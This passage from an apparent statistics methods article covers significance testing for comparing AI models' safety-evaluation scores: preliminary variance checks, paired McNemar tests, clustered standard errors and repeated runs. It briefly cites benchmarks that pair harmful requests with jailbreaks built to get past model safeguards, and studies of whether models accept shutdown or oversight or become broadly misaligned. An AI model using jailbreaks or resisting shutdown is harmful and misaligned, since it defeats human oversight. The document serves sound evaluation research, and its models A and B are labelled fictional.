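Zimmerman (2004), in *A note on preliminary tests of equality of variances*, simulated this procedure, using Levene's test to choose between Student's and Welch's t-tests for samples that differed in size and variance. The procedure failed to protect the significance level and, in Zimmerman's judgement, usually made the situation worse. The distortion was greater with small samples, a stringent significance level, and slight rather than extreme differences in variance.

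Flores and Ocaña (2018), in *Heteroscedasticity irrelevance when testing means difference*, repeated the exercise with 100,000 simulations per condition. They used an F test, which compares the ratio of the two sample variances with what chance would produce, and mention that Levene's test gave very similar results. The two-step procedure distorted the false positive rate in the same direction as Student's test alone, but less. Testing first is worse than always using Welch's test but, in these simulations, somewhat better than always using Student's.

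The table below shows the pattern for the groups of 10 and 60 described above, with the smaller group more variable. The figures come from an approximate calculation, not from either study. The calculation assumes normal scores and an F test at the 5% level.

| Ratio of standard deviations | Variances pass the check | False positives, Student always | False positives, check first | False positives, Welch always |
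| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 | 68% | 12% | 9% | 5% |
| 1.8 | 31% | 19% | 8% | 5% |
| 2.5 | 6% | 28% | 6% | 5% |

The check works best where the violation is most obvious. At a ratio of 2.5, the variances nearly always fail the check, the analyst nearly always uses Welch's test, and the error rate is close to 5%. Ten scores are too few to estimate a variance well, so at a ratio of 1.4 the variances pass more than two thirds of the time, and the analyst goes on to use a test with a 12% error rate. This explains Zimmerman's finding about slight differences.

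Zimmerman also noticed that Welch's test performs worse if analysts use it only after a preliminary test rejects equal variances. Its 5% false positive rate is an average over all possible samples. At a ratio of 1.8, by the same calculation, the rate is about 2% in samples that fail the check and 11% in those that pass. An analyst who uses Welch's test only after a failed check still gets the 2% rate in those samples, but in the rest gets the 21% rate of Student's test instead of Welch's 11%.

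One remedy is to make the check easier to fail. *The Impact of Levene's Test of Equality of Variances on Statistical Theory* (2010), a review that includes its own simulations, recommends a significance level between 15% and 25% for the preliminary test. At those levels, the full procedure kept false positives near 5% and had reasonable power. Flores and Ocaña likewise report, from Zimmerman's results, that the distortion disappeared at the 20% level. Few guided workflows for students would suggest a level that high, and a user who saw "p = 0.18" next to Levene's test would normally take it as a pass.

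The simpler remedy is to skip the check and always use Welch's test. The same review recommends this for general use because it found Welch's test nearly as powerful as the standard one even when the variances are equal. Zimmerman recommends it whenever the sample sizes differ. According to Flores and Ocaña's summary, Rasch, Kubinger and Moder want textbooks to teach it and software to offer it as the default. The case for this is strong because so little is lost. For A and B, it loses 15 of 398 degrees of freedom, which makes no noticeable difference. The main exception in safety work is a small group with few or no failures, as with model C.

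Nordstokke and Zumbo (2007) argue for regularly testing for equal variances before comparing means, because researchers in education and the behavioural sciences often compare groups that nobody has reason to think alike. They add that unequal variances affect rank tests too, so switching to those doesn't avoid the problem. Their premise is sound, and it applies well to two models from different developers. But having no basis for assuming equal variances is at least as good a reason to choose a test that doesn't assume them, which makes the check unnecessary.

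Reversing the check avoids part of the problem. An ordinary variance test starts by assuming the variances are equal, and a small sample rarely overturns that assumption. Flores and Ocaña instead use an equivalence test, in which the analyst must show that the variances are similar enough before using Student's test. Variances count as similar enough if they keep a nominal 5% false positive rate between 4% and 6%. This allows a variance ratio from about 0.1 to 10 with two groups of ten, but only from 0.78 to 1.29 with groups of 6 and 14. The procedure controlled false positives about as well as always using Welch's test, largely because small samples seldom prove similarity, so the analyst usually uses Welch's test anyway. In their worked example, a trial of two kinds of margarine on 18 people, the p-value was 0.277 by Student's test and 0.280 by Welch's.

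### The misspecification paradox

A more general objection applies to preliminary tests of any assumption. A statistical test's error rate is an average over every dataset that could have arisen, including those that would fail a preliminary check. If analysts run the test only on data that pass the check, those datasets are excluded, and the remaining data no longer follow the model that the test assumes. This happens even when the assumption being checked is true. Christian Hennig, a statistician at the University of Bologna, named this the "goodness-of-fit paradox" in 2007. *Should We Test the Model Assumptions Before Running a Model-based Test?* (Shamsudheen and Hennig, 2023), which reviews some eighty years of work on the subject, calls it the "misspecification paradox".

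Samples that pass a test for equal variances have more similar variances, on average, than random samples from the assumed model. For instance, when two normal populations have equal variances, samples of 10 and 60 scores will occasionally have a variance ratio above 2.3 by chance, and these pairs all fail an F test at the 5% level.

The economist Aris Spanos, a persistent defender of assumption testing, thinks this does not matter. Spanos (2018), in *Mis-Specification Testing in Retrospect*, criticises the alternative of relying on weak assumptions and general claims of robustness. Spanos (2021), in *Modeling vs. Inference in frequentist statistics*, gives a fuller argument, distinguishing modelling, which establishes whether the assumptions fit the data, from inference, which uses the model to answer the question of interest. For a large class of models, including the normal one, the data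 can be split into two statistically independent parts. One part carries all the information about the quantity of interest, and the other, made up of standardised residuals, can be used to test the assumptions. A check based only on the residuals therefore leaves the main test's error rate unchanged.

This is right for the comparison of two means when scores are normal and the true variances are equal. The ratio of the sample variances is then independent of Student's statistic, so Student's test has a false positive rate of exactly 5% among the samples that pass an F test. The paradox is real, but it does not change the false positive rate in this case.

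Spanos also objects to treating a check and the tests that follow it as one combined procedure, because this builds two fallacies into the analysis. The first is to assume that a particular alternative model is right because the check failed, when the failure shows only that something is wrong with the original model. The second is to conclude that an assumption holds because the check passed, when the check may have been too weak to detect a violation. Spanos recommends testing several assumptions jointly, revising the model and testing the revised one. Spanos (2023), in *Statistical Model Validation*, adds that missing a violation is more serious than raising a false alarm, because the analyst still has a chance to correct a false alarm when revising the model. This is a good reason to use the 15% to 25% levels mentioned above rather than run Levene's test at 5%.

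When Spanos published the argument on a statistics blog, Hennig replied in the comments. Hennig accepted most of the practical advice but argued that statisticians should study what analysts actually do. Most analysts run one test if a check passes and another if it fails, whatever they call the two stages, and the error rate that affects their readers is that of the whole sequence. In Hennig's example, a researcher checks four assumptions, all of them true, with independent tests at the 5% level. At least one check fails about 18.5% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185), and the researcher then revises a model that was fine. Whether this does any harm depends on what the researcher does next, so nobody can work it out unless that step is written down in advance.

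Spanos's argument is more convincing for an expert who has time to look at plots and try several models. But Hennig wants to analyse guided workflows, and most of their users won't revise a model three times. Spanos's independence result also assumes that the model is correct, so it offers no protection against undetected violations, which cause most of the damage in the unequal-variance cases in the table above.

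Yes/no scores are the extreme case of dependence between the check and the main test, because the median-centred Levene test and Student's test are then the same calculation. Student's test is therefore significant in every comparison that fails the check and in none that passes. Spanos defends checks on the ground that they and the main test are used to answer different questions, which is not true here.

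### Conditions for a useful preliminary test

Shamsudheen and Hennig are not against checking. They think the literature too pessimistic, partly because most studies consider either data that meet the assumption or data that violate it, when the purpose of a check is to tell the two apart. They analyse a field in which some share of datasets meets the assumption and the rest violate it in a particular way. They prove that for some value of this share, a two-step procedure has more power than either main test used alone, provided that four conditions hold:

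1. The standard test is clearly better than the alternative when the assumption is true.
2. The alternative is clearly better under the violation that the analyst has reason to expect.
3. The preliminary test is good at distinguishing these two situations.
4. The outcome of the preliminary test is approximately independent of both main tests.

A variance check before a t-test does not fully meet any of these conditions. It fails condition 1 because Welch's test loses almost nothing when the variances are equal. It meets condition 2 only when the groups differ in size. It fails condition 3 for small groups, and Shamsudheen and Hennig cite a 1990 study by Markowski and Markowski that found the F test ineffective at detecting the inequalities that matter for Student's test. It fails condition 4 completely for yes/no scores. None of the studies of variance checks in Shamsudheen and Hennig's review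 recommends the two-step procedure as a default, and Moser and Stevens recommend never testing for equal variances.

A check for heavy tails is more useful. In a simulation with groups of 20 and 30, Shamsudheen and Hennig used a normality test to choose between Welch's test and the Mann–Whitney rank test. When the scores came from a distribution with frequent extreme values, Welch's test missed a real difference 41% of the time and the rank test 26%. The two-step procedure missed it 27% of the time, nearly matching the rank test. Its false positive rate was slightly higher, at 5.2%.

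The same check did harm when the scores followed an exponential distribution, which has many small values and a long tail of large ones. Costs of damage often have roughly this shape. Welch's test was the better choice, missing 34% of differences while the rank test missed 49%. The normality test correctly detected that the scores were not normal, so the analyst used the rank test and also missed 49%. Shamsudheen and Hennig conclude that checks should detect violations that would make the main test's results misleading, rather than any departure from the assumption, and very few commonly used checks were designed that way.

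### Robust tests from the outset

If choosing a test from the data is unreliable, the analyst could instead choose one in advance that tolerates most problems. Höfler (2026), in *Robust tests should be the default, not the backup*, argues for this in psychology. Welch's test deals only with unequal variances. Höfler wants methods that also limit the influence of extreme values, such as robust regression, which gives unusual observations less weight. Running a robust test only as a backup produces two results, which tempts the analyst to report the more convenient one. If the analyst would trust the robust result whenever the two conflict, the standard test is unnecessary. Höfler adds that preliminary tests tend to miss serious violations in small samples and to detect trivial ones in large samples.

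Höfler's demonstration uses simulated scores for two groups of 30. Most scores in both groups come from the same skewed distribution, but each score has a 5% chance of being an outlier in the control group and a 15% chance in the experimental group. Ordinary regression estimates a group difference of 1.26 (p = 0.012), while robust regression estimates 0.36 (p = 0.307).

The example also shows the limits of a variance check. Levene's test gives a p-value of 0.011, so a workflow would correctly report unequal variances and move the analyst to Welch's test. Welch's p-value, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, is about 0.013. Switching tests barely changes the result because the groups are the same size and unequal variances were not the problem.

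Robust regression may still give the wrong answer. Höfler treats the outliers as coming from another population and regards the significant result as a false positive. But the outliers are three times as likely in the experimental group and shift a score upwards by 5 on average, so the true means of the two groups differ by about 0.5. If the scores measured the severity of harm caused by two AI models, the outliers would be the most severe harms, and a model that caused three times as many of them would be more dangerous. Robust regression effectively deleted two of the observations in the experimental group by giving them weights below one in a hundred million. That may be sensible for most psychological questionnaires, but a safety evaluator should first decide whether rare, severe failures are noise or the reason for running the test. Höfler acknowledges that robust regression has drawbacks,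 including inaccurate standard errors in small samples and a false confidence that can distract from flaws in the design.

Some robust methods fail on yes/no scores. The trimmed t-test, one of Höfler's recommended options, usually discards the highest and lowest 20% of scores in each group before comparing the averages. Model A's 20 unsafe responses and model B's 32 all fall within the top 40 scores of their groups, so trimming removes them all and leaves both models with a violation rate of zero and no variance. Pearce and Derrick's decision tree leads to a test of this kind, the Yuen–Welch test, when scores are not normal and their variances are unequal. An analyst who ran a mean-centred Levene test on A's and B's scores and then followed the tree would be dividing zero by zero.

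## What happens when both models answer the same items, or the items are related?

Shared items and related items both break independence. Ignoring the pairing created by shared items (error 3 in the list above) tends to hide real differences between models, while counting related items as independent (error 4) tends to produce false ones. Both errors are easy to make at once on many safety benchmarks.

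### The covariance term

Let D be the difference between the two models' scores on an item, B's minus A's. The average of D over all items is the gap between the models, and the variance of D expands like any squared difference:

Var(D) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)

The covariance measures how far the two sets of scores move together. It is the average over the items of (A's score − A's average) × (B's score − B's average). It is positive if the models tend to fail the same items and zero if their failures are unrelated. The two-sample formula leaves out the last term.

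Miller splits a score into a long-run average x and the luck of one run. The luck in A's run is independent of the luck in B's, so only the x parts can covary. A paired analysis therefore removes the variation in difficulty that the two models share, but none of the variation between runs.

The totals of 20 and 32 failures did not reveal how many requests the fictional models A and B both failed. Suppose the full breakdown is this:

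| | B unsafe | B safe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A unsafe | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| A safe | 17 | 163 | 180 |
| Total | 32 | 168 | 200 |

If the failures were unrelated, the models would share only about three. For yes/no scores, the covariance is the share of items that both models fail minus the product of the two violation rates, or 0.075 − 0.016 = 0.059. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54, and

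Var(D) = 0.090 + 0.134 − 2 × 0.059 = 0.106

The standard error of the difference is then √(0.106/200), or 2.3 percentage points, compared with 3.35 from the two-sample formula. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1.5 to 10.5 points and no longer includes zero. The paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.01.

McNemar's test reaches a similar result using only the 22 requests on which the models disagree:

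(17 − 5)² / (17 + 5) = 144/22 = 6.55

If the models were equally safe, this statistic would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.011. The approximation is rough with so few disagreements. The exact version, which treats the 22 disagreements as fair coin tosses, gives 0.017. The software library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) uses the exact version when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. The result is significant with either version, whereas the unpaired test gave a p-value of 0.07 on the same data. The margin is narrow, since a split of 16 to 6 would have given an exact p-value of 0.052.

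The next table keeps the violation rates at 10% and 16% and changes only the overlap.

| Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Correlation | Standard error (points) | Exact McNemar p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 32 | −0.15 | 3.6 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 17 | 29 | −0.01 | 3.4 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 10 | 22 | 0.31 | 2.8 | 0.050 |
| 15 | 5 | 17 | 0.54 | 2.3 | 0.017 |
| 20 | 0 | 12 | 0.76 | 1.7 | 0.0005 |

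### The cost of ignoring pairing

Suppose two models have equal true violation rates and their scores on the same items have a correlation of 0.54. The true standard error of the difference is then √(1 − 0.54), or 0.68, times the standard error used in the unpaired test. A gap must reach 1.96 unpaired standard errors to count as significant, which equals 2.89 true standard errors. A gap that large occurs by chance in about 0.4% of comparisons, although the test's nominal false positive rate is 5%.

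The unpaired test produces few false positives here, but it also misses more real differences than the paired test. If B's true violation rate is six percentage points above A's and the correlation is 0.54, the unpaired test detects the difference about 40% of the time and the paired test about 74%. Missing a real difference is often the more serious error for a safety evaluator, because a less safe model then passes as equal to its predecessor.

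If the models tend to fail different items, the covariance is negative and the unpaired test gives too many false positives. The effect is small when failures are rare, because the correlation can't be strongly negative. With failure rates of 10% and 16%, for example, it can't fall below −0.15. If two models each fail 13% of items and never fail the same one, the unpaired test's false positive rate is still only about 7%.

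### Measured correlations

How much pairing helps depends on the correlation between the two models' scores on the same items. Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks. An unpaired test with a nominal 5% false positive rate would give false positives about 1.9% of the time at a correlation of 0.3 and about 0.03% of the time at 0.7.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested pairing on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference was about the same as the variance of one model's score, which for two equally good models means a correlation of 0.5. On HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test and by 8 in a paired one. The invented numbers for A and B fit Wang's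 finding about variance, since the variance of their paired difference, 0.106, lies between their separate variances of 0.090 and 0.134. But all of Wang's data come from tests of correct answers, and refusals may behave differently, particularly if two developers have different policies on what to refuse.

The gain from pairing is largest when the two models are nearly identical, as with a model before and after compression. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in which each version answers about half the questions correctly and the two disagree on a tenth of all questions. The unpaired standard error is then about 2.2 times too large. Using a one-sided exact McNemar test, they found that a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B was worse than the original, although its accuracy was only 0.79 points lower (p = 0.00002).

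They also recommend removing items on which the two versions are unlikely to disagree, since these cost money to run and do not affect the test. For A and B, this would remove 178 of the 200 requests. That is fine when checking for deterioration, but it would distort the violation rates, which would be 23% for A and 77% for B on the remaining 22 requests.

In some datasets, pairing changes few conclusions. Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models on 1,497 shared questions. Pairing cut the standard error of a typical difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but five of the 15 model pairs differed significantly with or without it, before any correction for making 15 comparisons. A smaller standard error changes whether a difference is significant only when that difference is close to the threshold.

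In the malicious computer-use results discussed earlier, Mythos 5.1 failed 16 of the 112 tasks and Opus 5 failed seven, assuming each model made one attempt per task. The exact McNemar p-value could then range from 0.004, if Mythos 5.1 also failed all seven tasks that Opus 5 failed, to 0.09, if they had no failed tasks in common. Anthropic could settle this by also publishing the number of tasks that both models failed.

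### The clustered standard error

Related items are a problem even for a single model's score. Miller brought the usual remedy, the clustered standard error, into language model evaluation from the social sciences. It takes four steps:

1. Subtract the model's average score from its score on each item.
2. Add up the results within each cluster.
3. Square each cluster's total and add the squares.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of items.

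As a formula, with *c* for a cluster and *i* for an item in it:

SE_clustered = (1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_i − s̄) )² )

The clustered formula adds the deviations of the items in each cluster before squaring. The squared total includes each item's squared deviation, which is all that the ordinary formula uses, plus the products of the deviations for every pair of items in the cluster. These products are mostly positive when items in a cluster tend to be above or below average together, which increases the standard error, and they roughly cancel when the items are unrelated.

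In the earlier example of 40 requests in five wordings each, A's 20 failures could be all five wordings of four requests. Each of those four clusters would then have a total of 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, and each of the other 36 would have a total of 5 × (−0.1) = −0.5. The squares add up to 4 × 20.25 + 36 × 0.25 = 90, so the standard error is √90/200, or 4.7 points. This is √5 times the 2.1 points given by the ordinary formula, the same as if A had answered 40 requests once each. If A had instead failed one wording of each of 20 requests, the clustered standard error would be 1.6 points, below the ordinary 2.1, because the failures would be spread more evenly than expected by chance.

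For clusters of equal size *m*, a standard approximation gives the ratio of the clustered to the ordinary standard error:

ratio = √( 1 + (m − 1) r )

Here *r* is the intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between the scores of two items from the same cluster. A large ratio can therefore come from very similar items within clusters or from clusters with many items.

### Miller's measured ratios

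Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same school mathematics problems in several languages. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Miller's ratios.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Measured ratio | Implied *r*, for equal clusters | False positives at a nominal 5% |
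| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 0.54 | 52% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | 0.28 | 30% |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 0.09 | 7% |

If the true standard error is 3.05 times the calculated one, a gap that appears to be 1.96 standard errors from zero is only 1.96/3.05 = 0.64 standard errors from zero. Chance alone produces a gap at least that large 52% of the time, which is the false positive rate.

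This calculation assumes that the two models are equally good, that the average difference is roughly normal, and that the measured ratio is accurate. The weakest assumption is that the ratio, which Miller measured only for single scores, also applies to the difference between two models' scores. That assumption is reasonable if each model answers questions about its own set of passages. When both answer the same questions, a passage that is hard for both lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels in the difference. The 52% is therefore the error rate of an unpaired design on DROP, and the rate for paired comparisons could be much lower.

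Mandujano Reyes simulated benchmarks with 250 clusters of 8 to 24 questions and found average ratios of about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1, also for single scores. The ratio rose when clusters had more questions or the questions within them were more similar. Miller's figure of 3.05 is therefore near the upper end of the measured and simulated ratios, but safety benchmarks can have much larger clusters than DROP.

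### Clusters in recent safety benchmarks

Developers of safety benchmarks often create related items to find out whether a model still refuses when a request is reworded. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses six paraphrases of each question, such as whether a model would accept being shut down. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) starts from prompts in three existing benchmarks and adds up to five paraphrases of each. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, give models harmful requests in their original form, paraphrased, translated into Chinese, in mixed Chinese and English, and as indirect questions.

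In other benchmarks, the links between items are less obvious. The Chinese benchmark in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) presents each risk from a safety policy once as a question and once as a statement. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) combines a set of harmful requests with known jailbreaks, which rewrite a request to get past a model's safeguards. The largest clusters of related items are in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which expands 200 harmful behaviours into prompts translated into 60 languages.

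| Source | Prompts | What forms a cluster | Clusters | Ratio if a cluster's scores always agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaplan, one set of questions | 180 | Paraphrases of a question | 30 | 2.4 |
| *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* | About 10,000 | A prompt and its paraphrases | 2,000 | 2.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1,850 | Five forms of a request | 370 | 2.2 |
| *Who Judges the Judges?* | 538 | Question and statement on one risk | 269 | 1.4 |
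| Maple and colleagues | 264 requests, with up to 11 analysed jailbreaks each | Rewritten versions of a request | 264 | 3.3 |
| *How I Aligned Your Model* | 173,743 translated | Versions of a behaviour | 200 | 29 |

The last column is an upper limit, because versions of a request do not always get the same response. In Zhou and colleagues' results, responses to the five forms of a request were related but not identical. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of requests drew a safe response in their original form but an unsafe one in at least one other. If the forms had been independent, 26% to 58% of requests would have drawn an unsafe response at least once, but only 12% to 28% did. Some of this similarity may come from the translation software that produced three of the forms.

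Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. *RefusalBench* (2026), which compares refusals on biology research prompts, found an intraclass correlation of only about 0.022 between responses to the same prompt. With five items per cluster, this correlation would raise the standard error by 4%, which an analyst could ignore. With 870 items per cluster, as in *How I Aligned Your Model*, it would multiply the standard error by about 4.5, and two equally safe models tested on separate behaviours would appear to differ about two thirds of the time. The correlation between translations of one behaviour is probably higher than 0.022, because the *RefusalBench* figure covers responses from different models.

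### Which relation counts

A prompt can belong to several groups. In the MLCommons benchmark, each rewritten prompt shares its request with other prompts, its jailbreak technique with hundreds, and its hazard category, such as violent crime or privacy, with others still. Anthropic advises clustering on the unit of randomisation, meaning whatever the benchmark's developers drew separately.

How to cluster depends on the claim. To claim that one model is safer on other requests of these kinds, an analyst should cluster by request. To claim that it also resists other jailbreaks, the analyst would have to treat the jailbreaks as a sample too, and the analysis includes only 11. The 11 hazard categories need no clustering if the claim is about those categories, because Maple and colleagues chose them deliberately and selected 24 requests for each. The requests were not a random sample either, and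 no standard error corrects for how they were selected. They come from prompts that at least two of 12 systems had answered unsafely, and two reviewers then picked those that would be easy to rewrite.

Clustering by request also doesn't account for errors that affect the whole benchmark, such as those of an automatic grader. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ordinary standard errors in safety and ideology applications were 53% to 70% too small because they ignored variation between grader models and between prompt wordings, so the corrected values are 2.1 to 3.3 times as large. Some of this error cancels in a comparison. Kaplan points out that a grader's biases drop out of the difference if they are the same for both models.

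### Pairing and clustering together

When two models answer the same set of related items, Miller's formula applies the same four steps to the item-by-item differences between their scores, subtracting the average difference in the first step. The result accounts for both the dependence between the models' scores and the dependence among related items.

Suppose again that the 200 requests are 40 requests, each in five wordings. The 17 items that only B fails come from eight requests (three wordings each of three requests, two each of another three, and one each of two more), and the five that only A fails come from three other requests. The paired, clustered standard error is 3.4 points and the p-value is about 0.09. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.017, which is too low here because the test treats the 22 related disagreements as independent.

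The original unpaired test, which ignored both the pairing and the clusters, had a standard error of 3.35 points and a p-value of 0.07. It came closer to the right answer than the paired test that ignored the clusters. The two errors cancel here because pairing reduces the standard error by a factor of about 1.5, and accounting for the clusters increases it by almost exactly the same factor. With different numbers, either error could be larger. A workflow that moves the analyst from a two-sample test to a paired one without checking for related items can therefore make a comparison worse.

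Published totals leave the same ambiguity. Chandrahas reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Only total scores were public, so the test was unpaired, and Chandrahas calls three an upper bound because a paired test would be more powerful. This is right if the questions are independent, but related questions would increase the number of gaps that are not significant.

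Kaplan combines the two corrections to measure whether further training has made a model less safe. The method compares answers to the same paraphrase before and after the training, then repeatedly draws whole questions at random, with all their paraphrases, to see how much the average difference varies. As a check, 40 versions of the models answered everything twice. The two sets of answers from one version should not differ. The 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero for two of the 40 versions on questions about self-interest, one on questions about accepting oversight and none on harmful requests.

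These results are reassuring about the method's false positive rate, but they hardly test the clustering. When a model is compared with itself, its long-run averages are identical on every item and cancel. The remaining differences come from random variation between runs, which is independent across paraphrases. The differences form clusters only when they are larger on some questions than on others, which requires two different models.

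### Too few clusters

The clustered standard error is reliable only with many clusters, however many items they contain, because the formula estimates the variance from one squared total per cluster. If the totals are roughly normal, the standard error is typically off by about 11% with 40 clusters and about 35% with five. It also tends to be too small, because each cluster's total is measured from an average that includes the cluster's own items.

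*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) makes the main published objection to Miller's advice. In its simulations of benchmarks with 3 to 100 items, intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contained the true value too rarely. Even with 100 independent items, a 95% interval for one model's score contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Miller's paired and clustered intervals had the same problem on small benchmarks. Only Bayesian methods that allowed for the pairing or the clusters did well.

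Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their title suggests. They accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of items, and Miller's three examples have at least 250 clusters each. Their simulations also favour the Bayesian methods somewhat, because the simulated models' abilities came from the distribution that the Bayesian analysis assumed. They report, however, that the advantage usually remained when they changed that distribution. Their warning about small benchmarks can still apply to larger safety benchmarks, because when failures are rare, a paired comparison depends on the few items where the models disagree. Models A and B disagree on 22 of 200 items.

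*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a study of a small model that trains on problems it sets itself, uses a simpler correction. Its exam has 889 items generated from 25 templates. The study multiplies the clustered variance by 25/24 and uses the t-distribution with 24 degrees of freedom, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.06 (with five clusters, it would be 2.78). After this correction, the gain from the third round of training was distinguishable from zero in only one of four repetitions, although the average gain was 5.7 points.

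An exact test avoids the normal approximation. If A and B were equally safe, each request's net difference would be as likely to favour one model as the other. In the example above, 11 requests have a net difference, so the signs can be assigned in 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways. Of these, 248 give a gap of six points or more in either direction, so the p-value is 248/2,048 ≈ 0.12.

None of these methods can make up for having too few clusters. Extra paraphrases reduce the random variation from wording and from run to run, but not the variation between requests. With 30 questions, Kaplan could detect a change of about 3 percentage points when a model nearly always gave the safe answer, but only changes of about 6.5 to 11 points for models that gave it less often. Detecting a 5-point change in those models would take 50 to 140 questions.

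## What happens when repeated runs are counted as separate observations?

Repeated runs of one item form the tightest possible cluster, because even the wording stays the same. Evaluators collect them because a single answer may be unrepresentative and rerunning an item is usually less work than writing a new one. But five runs of 200 requests produce 1,000 rows, and a t-test will treat them as 1,000 independent observations unless the analyst first averages the rows for each request. Skipping that step is error 5 in the list above.

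Repeated runs are easy to mistake for separate observations because they are independent in one sense. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychology research with language models, explains that repeated answers in fresh contexts may be independent draws from the model's output for one prompt, but they are not independent in the way that different people's answers are. Yesterday's run of request 17 gives no information about the random variation in today's run, but it does give information about request 17.

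### Variation between items and between runs

Miller's split of a score into x, the long-run average on an item, and ε, the luck of one run, makes it possible to work out what extra runs achieve. With *n* items and *K* runs of each, the variance of a model's average score is

[ Var(x) + σ²/K ] / n

where σ² is the variance between runs of the same item, averaged over all items. Extra runs shrink only the σ² part. Extra items shrink both.

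The benefit of extra runs therefore depends on how large σ² is. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, which makes σ² twice as large as Var(x). Two runs per question cut the variance of the average by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

The correlation between two runs of the same item measures the same balance:

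r = Var(x) / ( Var(x) + σ² )

In Miller's example, r is 1/3. For the fictional models A and B, suppose r is 0.8. If A responds unsafely to a request on one run, it has an 82% chance of doing so on the next, compared with 2% after a safe response. A's variance of 0.090 splits into 0.072 between requests and 0.018 between runs.

With these numbers, running every request five times reduces the standard error of A's violation rate only from 2.1 percentage points to 1.9, and running each one a thousand times would still leave it at 1.9. If the evaluators had instead collected their 1,000 answers from 1,000 unrelated requests, the standard error would be 0.95 percentage points.

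Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove σ² with less computation, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. In a true/false version of the example, the model would always get a question right if it previously did so 60% of the time, and always get it wrong if it previously got it right 40% of the time. The variation between runs disappears, but Var(x) triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra runs can't reduce that.

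### The design effect

An analyst who pools all *K* × *n* answers as independent divides the whole variance by *K* × *n*, although *K* runs reduce only the σ² part. The true variance of the average is larger than the pooled figure by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (K − 1) r

This is the square of the ratio given earlier for clusters of equal size, with each item's runs as a cluster. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits the formula to Kish's work on survey sampling and cites Hurlbert's term "sacrificial pseudoreplication" for the error of pooling repeated measurements. With five runs and r = 0.8, the design effect is 4.2, so 1,000 answers from A hold as much information as about 238 independent ones. Adding more runs cannot raise this equivalent number of independent answers above 200/0.8 = 250.

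Sample sizes in real studies shrink in the same way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examines models that start to misbehave broadly after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. It treats a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to them as one cluster, which reduces 670 graded answers to 52 prompts in one analysis. However, one set of its tests uses 195 rows where the same rule would give 75 clusters, an exception the paper notes.

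Some publications mix the two units. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a reference refusal for four of 328 prompts. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in total, and did not say how many of those were harmful. Users receive responses, so the rate per response is the one that matters to them, and readers can't calculate it from the card. Kaur recommends that evaluators report the unit they counted, the number of runs per prompt and an estimate of r.

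### Five runs of models A and B

Suppose the evaluators run all 200 requests five times on each model and the violation rates stay at 10% and 16%. Extra runs don't change the covariance between the two models.

The table compares four ways of analysing the results. The last two columns show each test's false positive rate at a nominal 5% significance level. These rates are for two models that are equally safe but otherwise resemble A and B, with r = 0.8 and a correlation of 0.54 between their single-run scores.

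| Analysis | Standard error (points) | z | False positives, different items | False positives, shared items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 answers per model, unpaired | 1.5 | 4.0 | 34% | 11% |
| 200 item averages per model, unpaired | 3.1 | 1.95 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 pairs of answers | 1.0 | 5.8 | Not applicable | 28% |
| 200 pairs of item averages | 1.9 | 3.2 | Not applicable | 5% |

When the models share items, the last row is the right analysis, and its p-value is about 0.001. Pooling all the answers gives z = 4.0, which also overstates the evidence, but by less than the design effect of 4.2 would suggest. Pooling makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 2.05, but ignoring the shared items makes it too large by a factor of about 1.6, so the two errors partly cancel.

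How well the two errors cancel depends on the number of runs, which is unrelated to whether the models differ. The false positive rate for shared items happens to be almost exactly 5% with three runs per request, but it is 24% with ten. An analyst who notices the shared items but not the repeated runs might match A's first run with B's first, A's second with B's second, and so on. This produces 1,000 pairs and a false positive rate of 28%, compared with 11% for the test that ignores both.

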